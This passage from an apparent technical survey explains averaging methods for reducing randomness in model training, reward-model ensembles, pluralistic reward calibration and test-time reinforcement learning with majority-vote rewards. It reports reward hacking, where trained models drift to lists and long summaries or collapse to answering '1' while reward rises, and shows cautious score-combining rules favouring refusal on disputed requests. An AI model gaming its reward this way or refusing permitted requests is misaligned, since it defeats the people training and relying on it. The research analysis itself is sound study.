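Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, introduced the term while training image classifiers with very few labels. Their method, *temporal ensembling*, keeps a running average *Z* of the network's outputs for each training example. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), it adds the latest output *z*:

$$Z\leftarrow\alpha Z+(1-\alpha)z,\qquad \tilde z=\frac{Z}{1-\alpha^{t}}.$$

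The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight of old outputs shrinks, and *t* counts the epochs so far. *Z* starts at zero, so the division corrects early averages that would otherwise be too low. The result, $\tilde z$, is the target for the next epoch. For example, if α is 0.6 and a moderation model gives a post "toxic" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in the first three epochs, the next target is about 0.68.

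The loss adds the ordinary loss on labelled examples to the squared difference between output and target on all examples, labelled or not. The weight of the squared difference has to rise slowly from zero, or the network gets stuck in a useless solution. On photographs of house numbers with only 500 labels, the method cut the error rate from 31.6% to 5.1%. With all 73,257 labels, it made almost no difference.

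Its accuracy also hardly fell when Laine and Aila replaced half the labels with random ones. When annotators disagree about a post, though, the averaging may play down the label from the only one who understood the joke.

Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per epoch, which is slow on large datasets. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the weights instead. Their *mean teacher* is a second copy of the network whose weights θ′ follow the student's weights θ after every training step:

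$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t.$$

With α at 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The student learns from the labels and from a penalty on the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With 250 labeled house-number images, this method reduced the error rate from 27.8% to 4.4%.

Tarvainen and Valpola warn of "confirmation bias". The targets come from the network itself, so if they are wrong and are weighted too heavily, they stop it from learning anything new. The same could happen with a tendency that comes from the random seed. If a moderation model leans towards removing some kind of post early in training, its average leans that way too, and the penalty then discourages it from changing.

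### Averaging weights and dropout masks

*Stochastic weight averaging* leaves the loss alone. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, train a network most or all of the way as usual, then continue with a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that stays high or repeatedly jumps back up. This keeps the weights moving among good solutions. At intervals the method adds the current weights *w* to an average of the *n* sets collected so far:

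$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}}\leftarrow\frac{n\,w_{\mathrm{SWA}}+w}{n+1}.$$

An average of weights can stand in for an average of outputs when the checkpoints are close together. Write $f(\theta)$ for the output on some input and $\bar\theta$ for the mean of *n* checkpoints. Near $\bar\theta$, the output changes almost linearly with the weights:

$$f(\theta_i)\approx f(\bar\theta)+(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^{\top}\nabla f(\bar\theta).$$

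Averaging both sides over the checkpoints removes the last term, because deviations from a mean add to zero. That leaves $f(\bar\theta)\approx\frac1n\sum_i f(\theta_i)$, so a single network's output is roughly the average of all the checkpoints' outputs.

The approximation fails for networks trained from different starting weights. For example, one network's first internal unit might detect slurs and its second quotation marks, while another network has them in the opposite order. The two networks may behave identically, but averaging their weights gives two units that each respond partly to slurs and partly to quotation marks.

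*Dropout averaging*, usually called Monte Carlo dropout, keeps using dropout after training. The model processes each input perhaps twenty times, with different parts switched off each time, and averages the outputs.

| Method | What it averages | Extra cost in training | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | Outputs from successive epochs | One stored target per example | 1 |
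| Mean teacher | Weights after every step | A copy of the weights, and a teacher pass at each step | 1 |
| Stochastic weight averaging | Weights at intervals late in training | A copy of the weights | 1 |
| Dropout averaging | Outputs with different parts switched off | None | About 20 |

### Which versions does one run contain?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that checkpoints of an image classifier from one training run mostly agreed in their predictions, while networks from runs with different starting weights disagreed much more. They also sampled new networks around a finished one in four ways, including dropout. The samples' predictions all stayed close to the original's, and none resembled those of a network from another run. The difference was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

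Researchers say that each run settles in its own *basin*, a region of weights with low loss. Izmailov and colleagues stress that their average stays in the same basin as the ordinary run. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes methods meant to visit several basins in one run. These methods raise the learning rate at intervals to drive the network out of one basin so that it can settle in the next.

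*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) found that averaging weights within a run reduced differences between runs by much more than this reasoning would suggest. In image classifiers trained with three seeds, using running averages of the weights instead of the final weights cut churn on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 11.7% with one type of network and from 23.7% to 20.1% with another. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, churn fell from 29.4% to 15.3%. The best of these reductions match or exceed what co-distillation achieved, with half the training.

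The two findings are compatible if chance affects a run in two ways. It determines which basin the run ends up in, and also where in the basin the weights happen to be when training stops. Suppose that on some input the first effect has variance $a^2$ and the second $b^2$, and that the averaged checkpoints are independent of each other within the basin. Averaging *n* checkpoints from each of two runs then gives an expected squared difference of

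$$2\left(a^2+\frac{b^2}{n}\right).$$

If both variances are 0.02, averaging ten checkpoints reduces the difference from 0.08 to 0.044, but no number of checkpoints can bring it below 0.04. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so in practice the difference shrinks more slowly. A running average can therefore remove the effect of when training happened to stop, but it doesn't sample any other run.

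Early stopping may also explain the fall in churn. The researchers kept each average from the point in training where its loss on held-out data was lowest, but compared it with an ordinary network trained to the end. Networks that train for longer fit more of the quirks in their data, and may do so in different ways. Without a comparison to ordinary networks stopped at the same point, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from averaging rather than from stopping early.

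Fixing and publishing the random seed makes a model's verdicts easier to reproduce but no less arbitrary. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single starting weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount a computer can represent. Repeating this with different weights produced about as much variation between the finished networks as changing all the starting weights did. In their main experiments, pairs of networks disagreed on about 10.7% of pictures, almost regardless of which source of randomness varied.

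The early evidence on text is weaker. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, reported that an aggressive form of weight averaging reduced the standard deviation of performance across seeds by 72% on average. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, compared individual answers as well as scores. They fine-tuned a language model with ten seeds to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with and without stochastic weight averaging. Averaging made most of the models slightly more accurate, but its effect on agreement between them was mixed. Some seeds handled sentences with negations such as "not good" much better than others, and averaging increased errors on such sentences for two seeds.

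### When the data change too

All these experiments kept the training data fixed. Prastalo and Jablonka also varied the data, in nine chemistry tasks with 304 to 4,658 training examples each. They trained a small network on each of ten *bootstraps*, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size. Each bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats others. They then compared all 45 pairs of networks. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, but 8.0% to 21.8% of their predictions differed.

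They then tested six remedies. Three did not change the training data: stochastic weight averaging, dropout averaging, and an ensemble of five networks trained on one bootstrap with different seeds. Two used *bagging*, Breiman's method of training each member of an ensemble on its own bootstrap, with ensembles of two and five networks. The last was *twin-bootstrap*, which Prastalo and Jablonka propose. It trains two networks together on different bootstraps, with a strong penalty on the symmetric KL divergence between their outputs, and averages those outputs when predicting. The table shows the percentage of predictions that flipped on four of the nine tasks.

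| | Liver injury | Genetic mutation | Entry to the brain | Heat stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16.8 | 15.2 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| Weight averaging | 17.3 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 16.9 |
| Dropout averaging | 17.8 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 20.1 |
| Five seeds, same data | 17.0 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 17.2 |
| Bagging, two networks | 12.8 | 11.2 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| Bagging, five networks | 8.4 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| Twin-bootstrap | 14.1 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

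The three methods that did not alter the data had no consistent effect on the flip rate across the nine tasks, with changes ranging from −22.3% to +12.5%. Heat stability was the only task on which any of them helped much. Five-network bagging cut the rate by 40% to 54% on every task, with no loss of accuracy. Twin-bootstrap's flip rate was a median 45% lower than that of two-network bagging, which takes about as much training. Twin-bootstrap reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but by 7.1 points on heat stability, where the low flip rate does not justify the loss. It also has to run both networks for every prediction, so producing a single model would still require distillation.

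The design of the test gives bagging an advantage. The test treats each bootstrap as a newly collected sample. A single network trains on one bootstrap, which contains about 63% of the available molecules. Five-network bagging uses five bootstraps from the same pool, which together contain more than 99% of it, so any two bagged ensembles have seen nearly the same molecules. A real developer can resample the data already collected but can't draw four more samples from the wider population. In practice, bagging would therefore probably reduce the dependence on which data someone happened to collect by less than the 40% to 54% found in the test.

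The negative result is more certain, and it fits Gupta and colleagues' point that versions trained on the same sample share that sample's quirks. So plain averaging mainly removes dependence on whatever differs between the versions.

Agreement penalties follow this rule less closely. Prastalo and Jablonka also varied how much data the two jointly trained networks shared. Across 11 datasets, churn fell by an average of 10.1 percentage points when the networks shared no data, 7.7 points when they used independent bootstraps, and 5.3 points when they used the same bootstrap. Even when both networks trained on the same data, the penalty reduced dependence on the data far more than averaging five seeds did. This is probably because a strong penalty keeps each network from fitting details that the other misses, and many of those details are quirks of the sample.

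As with co-distillation, the strength of the penalty has to suit the model. Prastalo and Jablonka fine-tuned ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on chemical notation, with the penalty that had suited the small networks. Nearly all the churn on one task vanished because the model gave every molecule the most common answer. With a penalty thirty times weaker, accuracy held up and churn fell by 9% to 76% on each of the six tasks they tried.

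Predictions were also least stable for rare cases. In the task of predicting whether molecules can enter the brain, 78% of the molecules can. Predictions flipped 5.2% of the time for these molecules and 18.0% of the time for the rest. Toxic posts are a small minority on most platforms, so a moderation model's average churn could similarly be much lower than its churn on toxic posts, which matter most.

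It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Leaving out a third of a pretraining corpus may change what a model can learn much less than leaving out a third of a few hundred molecules does for a small network. The comparison is closer for the later stages of training, where a developer may use only a few thousand examples of refusals or moral judgments, labelled by a small group of people. Averaging over seeds alone could leave most of the arbitrariness at those stages.

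### Averaging the weights of language models

In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025), Nishida, Isonuma and Oda tracked individual answers from seven language models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through pretraining. Many answers kept switching between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training, and larger models were not reliably steadier. Averaging the weights of up to 20 recent checkpoints, or taking a majority vote among them, made answers switch less often.

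The stopping point may be arbitrary, so neighbouring checkpoints count as alternative versions of the model, and averaging them makes the result depend less on where training stopped. However, two successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them, so they would agree more than single checkpoints do even if averaging had no other effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about a second pretraining run, which might converge on different answers and keep producing them.

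Developers can also average the weights from separate runs, as long as the runs all start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, calls this "seed merging" and suggests that it can make a model more robust. Seed merging needs several fine-tuning runs but no student, so it avoids the extra computation of distillation and the randomness that training a student adds.

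Merging models with different skills doesn't have the same effect, because a merge that uses only one run of each specialist includes the chance effects of that run. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) combined four specialised models into one and repeated the merge with three different seeds for one of the four. When the specialists' changes were added at full strength, the merged model's general accuracy fell by 6.3 to 10.1 points, depending on the seed.

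Runs that share a starting point may also have little independent variation, which limits what averaging them can add. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 sets of adapters, which are small groups of weights added to a model and trained while the rest of it stays fixed. Adapters from different seeds had almost unrelated weights but computed nearly the same function, and adding seeds to an ensemble stopped helping at about 12. Adding a member built on a different pretrained model still improved accuracy.

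*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows the same thing in individual errors. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model at four training-set sizes, using three new seeds for each. Versions that differed only in seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions, and all nine runs at three of the four sizes got the same 18 items wrong. Churn was much higher in Gomez and colleagues' toxicity experiments, at 8.3%, so how much churn seed merging could remove depends heavily on the task.

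Averaging models can also lose correct answers that one of them gave. *Model Merging* (2026) measures this with a "negative transfer rate", which is the share of questions the merged model gets wrong among those that at least one original model answers correctly. The same measure would show how many correct answers are lost by merging runs that differ only in seed, though only for questions with an agreed answer.

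Merged models could be tested on value-laden inputs in the same way as distilled students. A developer would build two merged models from separate sets of fine-tuning runs and count the disputed requests they treat differently. If the two models agreed, the developer could stop worrying about the fine-tuning seed, though not about the pretraining seed.

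## Does averaging reward models make the values less arbitrary?

The methods so far combine versions of the model that answers users. A developer can also combine versions of the reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training. Those grades largely determine which answers a chatbot learns to favour, so chance variation in the reward model can directly affect the chatbot's values.

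### From preferences to behaviour

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, a person or another AI model picks the better answer. The reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer, then learns to give an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If the annotator preferred *y*⁺ to *y*⁻, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

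The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for the first answer gives 88%.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers but charges a price λ for each unit of KL divergence from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

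$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Dividing by a small λ magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to help with a borderline request or refuse it. One reward model scores helping half a point above refusing, and another, trained with a different seed, scores it half a point below. If λ is 0.1, training with the first reward model produces a chatbot that helps 99.3% of the time, and training with the second produces one that refuses 99.3% of the time.

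### Alike on familiar answers, different on new ones

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models depend on the random seed. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest models, with three billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

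The reward models agreed much less when picking the best of 16 new summaries. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary 40% of the time, and two that differed only in the fine-tuning seed did so 57% of the time. The figures for answers from a chat assistant were similar, at 44% and 55%. Some of the 16 candidates were probably about equally good, so different picks don't necessarily reflect different judgments. But the reward models' rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, as the language model's answers moved away from the kind the reward models had learned from.

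Five reward models combined chose better summaries than a single one did. Each method picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in pretraining seed. These figures measure quality, not whether two separate ensembles would choose the same summaries.

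Some errors survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries also doubled in length. All the reward models gave high scores to lists and long summaries, so averaging the scores didn't correct these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves a language model towards answers so unlike the training data that all the reward models misjudge them in the same direction.

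Reward models can share a slant in values in the same way. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another from the same developer, trained on the same preferences but built on Meta's Llama, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed only with about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

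If every reward model in an ensemble were built on the same base model, the ensemble would inherit that model's slant, no matter how many seeds it covered. This slant is arbitrary too, because a developer who picks Llama for its accuracy or convenience hasn't decided to put freedom above love. Averaging could reduce the slant only if the ensemble included reward models built on several base models.

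### Combining the scores

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same number to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change it. Each reward model can therefore have a different zero point. This doesn't matter if the developer averages the scores, because every answer's average shifts by the same amount. But it makes the median and the minimum meaningless. For example, a reward model that happens to score everything ten points lower than the others would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

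Even when reward models score on a common scale, different rules for combining their scores can lead to different answers. In this invented example, five reward models score three responses to a user who wants help exposing a colleague's affair.

| | Help fully | Help with a warning | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Reward model 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Reward model 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
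| Reward model 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward model 5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Median | **2** | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.2 | **1.6** | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.4 | 0.4 | **0.5** |

The median favours full help, the mean favours help with a warning, and the two cautious rules favour refusal, although only one of the five reward models scores refusal highest. Refusal wins under the cautious rules because no reward model gives it a low score, whether or not any gives it a high one. On value-laden requests, these rules will tend to favour the least disputed response, which may often be bland.

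Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the cautious rules are closely related. They all come from the formula

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the minimum. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). In the example, help with a warning scores highest when β is 1, and refusal scores highest when β is 0.25. The developer has to choose β, and in a case like this the choice decides whether the chatbot helps.

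Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rule for combining the reward models' scores made little difference to quality. With their largest reward models and different pretraining seeds, the win rate on summaries ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. The cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest models, whose scores were probably noisier. The mean is therefore a reasonable default when the versions differ only by seed.

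### Holding back where scores vary

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) kept the mean as the score and used the spread to decide how far training may move the language model. They trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. Even a correct answer about who created Superman got widely different scores. On four benchmarks, the variance of the ten scores for a good answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. The gap between good and bad answers also varied substantially, so the reward models differed in more than their zero points.

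The ten reward models differed only in their final layers. The researchers partly trained one model, froze it and gave it ten separate final layers, each with 2,048 weights. Because the models shared everything else, their scores should be more alike than those from ten full training runs. But the final layers trained for only half a pass over the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. The variances show that scores can be unstable, but they are a poor estimate of how much full retraining would change the scores.

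The method multiplies the price of moving away from the starting model by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the scores. The ideal result becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,\bar r(x,y)/(\lambda\sigma^2(x,y))}.$$

When λ is 1, training multiplies the weight of an answer with a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1 by about 7.4. If the variance is 4 instead, training multiplies the weight by only about 1.6.

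Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times without it, and judged the results with a larger reward model. With the method, the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5% and the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, while the average score hardly changed. But all the runs used the same ten final layers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of retraining the reward models. Variances above 3 between those layers' scores also make the penalty for moving away from the starting model several times larger overall, which would keep the runs closer together even if the penalty were the same for every answer.

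Where the reward models' scores conflict, this method mostly leaves the starting model's behaviour unchanged. That is sensible if the starting model is a safe default. But the starting model's answers also depend on the random seed used in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so the method preserves that seed's arbitrary effects on disputed requests.

The spread in an ensemble's scores can also be a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the spread was only weakly related to a reward model's mistakes, partly because all the models in the ensemble came from one language model.

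### Averaging the weights instead

Running five or ten reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averaged their weights into one model. As with other weight averaging, this works only because the runs start close together. Averaging checkpoints from a single run helped less because they were too similar.

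In experiments on summaries, a language model trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an AI judge. Training for too long still lowered quality, but the decline started later.

Averaging weights doesn't just imitate averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified network of two layers, in which the first layer detects features of an answer and the second gives them weight. Let $f_i$ be 1 if run *i* has learned a feature and 0 if it hasn't, and let *p* be the share of runs that have. The feature counts only if both layers use it, so its strength in the combined model is

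$$\underbrace{\frac1k\sum_i f_i\cdot f_i=p}_{\text{averaging scores}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\Big(\frac1k\sum_i f_i\Big)\Big(\frac1k\sum_i f_i\Big)=p^2}_{\text{averaging weights}}.$$

In the weight-averaged model, a feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a strength of 0.81, but one that 20% learn drops to 0.04. This is useful when the rare features are memorised mistakes. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than the score average did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. But by the same calculation, weight averaging would also weaken a rare feature that is useful, such as the ability to tell a quoted slur from a real one.

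Weight averaging also leaves only one score for each answer, so the developer can no longer see where the versions' scores differed. It can't combine reward models built on different base models, and averaging across base models is the only kind that might reduce the slant Christian and colleagues found. If every reward model gives higher scores to long summaries, Ramé and colleagues expect the average to do so too.

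### When people disagree, not seeds

All of these methods treat disagreement as noise around a correct score. That is reasonable when the disagreement comes from different random seeds, but wrong when it comes from people who hold different values. An ensemble of models that differ only in their seeds may not detect the second kind.

Suppose 63% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. A well-trained reward model gives A a lead of about 0.53 points, because σ(0.53) is 0.63. Every version trained on these annotators learns roughly the same lead, so the lead barely varies across the ensemble, even though the question divides people. Reinforcement learning with λ at 0.1 can then produce a chatbot that gives answer A 99.5% of the time, though only 63% of annotators prefer it.

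A developer should average out differences between reward models that come from random seeds, but differences that come from people's values require a decision about whose preferences count and how the chatbot should respond when they conflict. Suppose three reward models trained on one group of annotators score an answer 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and three trained on another group score it −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. Averaging within each group gives 1 and −1 and removes only the random variation, but averaging all six gives 0, which misrepresents both groups as indifferent.

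In a second set of experiments, Banerjee and colleagues treated differences in taste as if they were measurement error. They asked language models to estimate the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its beauty, and handled a wide range like a large variance between reward models. Training then pushes the model less strongly towards writing that some people love and others hate.

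*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several reward models so that people's disagreement stays visible. For a pair of answers, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer the first, and let $\hat p$ be the share of reward models, weighted by importance, that score the first higher. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if the two shares match, and its error is the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over many pairs.

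A single reward model always ranks one of the two answers higher, so its $\hat p$ can only be 0 or 1. If people split 63 to 37, its error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. Two reward models that disagree, weighted 0.63 and 0.37, would have no error on that pair.

To build such a set, Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model on the annotators' vote shares, not just the majority's choice. They train each additional model on what the earlier ones fail to explain, then readjust the weights. They tested this on four datasets, in which the average majority ranged from 63% to 84%. On each, a set of two to four reward models had lower error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

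The developer then trains a separate chatbot with each reward model. They can show users several answers, blend the answers into one, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. A random pick makes every answer depend on chance again, but the odds now reflect how people are divided rather than which random seeds were used in training. Halpern and colleagues also show how to drop reward models that differ extremely from the population without losing much calibration, and they warn that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested issues. Deciding which models to drop and when to stay neutral or refuse involves further value judgments.

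Chance also still affects the result. Many different sets of reward models can produce the same shares, and we can't tell from preference data without annotators' names which set corresponds to real groups of people. So two training runs could both match the public perfectly on every pair and still produce different chatbots for users to choose from.

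## What happens when a language model is trained towards its own majority answer?

Majority-vote rewards do without a reward model, because the language model's own commonest answer takes the place of the correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known form, test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the very questions it has to answer. For each question, the method works as follows:

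1. The model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer, such as a number, and takes the commonest result as the label.
3. Of the 64 answers, 32 go into training. Each earns a reward of 1 if its result matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.
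5. The updated model answers again, and a new vote sets a new label.

The most common answer counts as the majority even if it has far fewer than half the votes. All the votes are samples from one model, not from separate training runs.

### Gains without an answer key

The method can work very well. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, Zuo and colleagues raised accuracy on the contest problems of AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, and on MATH-500, a broader set of problems, from 46.7% to 83.4%. The MATH-500 result was close to what they got by training on the correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains of more than 20 points on some tasks and almost none on others, with large gains only where the model already suited the task.

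Surprisingly, the method works even on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the majority answer, which serves as the label, was initially correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that 6 of 32 answers share a wrong result and win the vote, 2 are correct, and the other 24 are wrong in various ways. The 6 wrongly get a reward and the 2 wrongly get none, but the other 24 correctly get none. Three quarters of the rewards are therefore right even though the label is wrong. The effect depends on wrong answers being scattered across different results.

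Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a deeper explanation. Each training step adds up the changes to the weights that hundreds of questions call for. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label does little harm by itself. Wrong labels matter if they push the weights in a common direction. For *B* pushes $v_i$ of typical size *s*, the size of their sum is given by

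$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=B\,s^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big),$$

where ρ is their average alignment, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Unrelated pushes add up in proportion to √*B*, but pushes with something in common eventually add up in proportion to *B*.

For example, suppose the correct pushes from 256 questions have an alignment of 0.02, roughly what Wilson and colleagues measured, and 30% of the questions also contribute an error of the same size. If the errors are unrelated, their sum is 22% as large as the sum of the correct pushes. If the errors have an alignment of 0.04, their sum is 45% as large. With ten times as many questions, the percentage falls to 8% for unrelated errors but only to 43% for aligned ones.

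Wilson and colleagues tested how reward errors affect the direction of the training update by corrupting correct rewards. Reversing 20% of them at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered the cosine between the new direction and the correct one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule reversed about 30%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. On mathematics problems, the majority vote's errors were as unrelated to each other as those of a random reward.

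Even so, correct rewards eventually did better. After 20 training steps, majority rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 84.5%. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts with both, 24 and 26 points. Majority rewards mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

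### The feedback loop

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote among 32 answers to illustrate what can go wrong. Eighteen share a wrong result, ten are correct, and four are wrong in other ways. The eighteen earn the reward, while the correct answers get nothing. The update makes the wrong result more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin, and the correct result becomes harder to recover.

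The usual training algorithm, GRPO, strengthens this effect when the vote is weak. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, in units of the standard deviation. If a share *f* of the answers earns the reward, each of them gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each sample that gave the most common answer gets a push of 0.33 if that answer has 90% of the votes, and 3 if it has only 10%. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that training can therefore commit quickly to an answer that hardly any samples support. When every sample agrees, the push is zero, so a question the model unanimously gets wrong provides no signal to correct the error.

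Taking more samples doesn't help when the model prefers a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the luck of a particular sample from the model's underlying preference, and more samples remove only the luck. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with 3 samples, 21% with 15, and about 5% with 63.

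In the worst cases, training destroys the model's abilities while the reward keeps improving. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum reward was 2, one point for agreement and one for putting the answer in the required format. The model's answers had collapsed to "1", so they agreed almost perfectly.

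Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave increasingly uniform answers to AIME 2025. Agreement among its answers approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. That accuracy fell only from 0.8%, but rewarding the majority answer also cut the model's accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 39.5% to 10.9%. Of the 30 combinations of model and test that Wang and colleagues tried with Zuo and colleagues' method, three collapsed completely.

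Shared weights let unrelated errors cancel, but they can also spread a common error. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more the model ended up giving every problem the same answer. In the paper's simulations, the initial majority was correct on 80% of the problems and the possible answers were evenly balanced overall, so only chance in the sampling could make a run collapse to a single answer. Wilson and colleagues' more favourable results cover only 20 steps, and even in that span the errors of successive steps had started to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

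A collapse is also hard to undo. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a collapsed model favoured the same letter on all 64 multiple-choice questions and got 12% right. The researchers varied how strongly training encouraged the model to keep trying other answers. In three of four runs, reversing a collapse took stronger encouragement than preventing one.

A model can agree with itself more while becoming less accurate on questions outside the training set. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) fine-tuned a chart-reading model on the majority answer among its own eight answers to each question, using supervised training instead of rewards. On chart types left out of training, accuracy fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points, while the model became more consistent with itself.

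### Correct answers that lose the vote

Shen and colleagues measured how often a model produces a correct answer that loses the vote. They took 32 answers per question and compared the share of questions with at least one correct answer to the share where the answer chosen by vote was correct. They found a gap between the two shares in the models they had trained with majority rewards, and it was especially wide for a small model on contest problems.

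Wilson and colleagues report that after ten steps of training with majority rewards, at least one of 64 samples was correct on 86.2% of hard mathematics problems, but the correct answer won the vote on only 54.1%. So on about 32% of the problems, the model produced a correct answer that lost the vote. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the 32% overstates how often the model could solve a problem that the vote got wrong.

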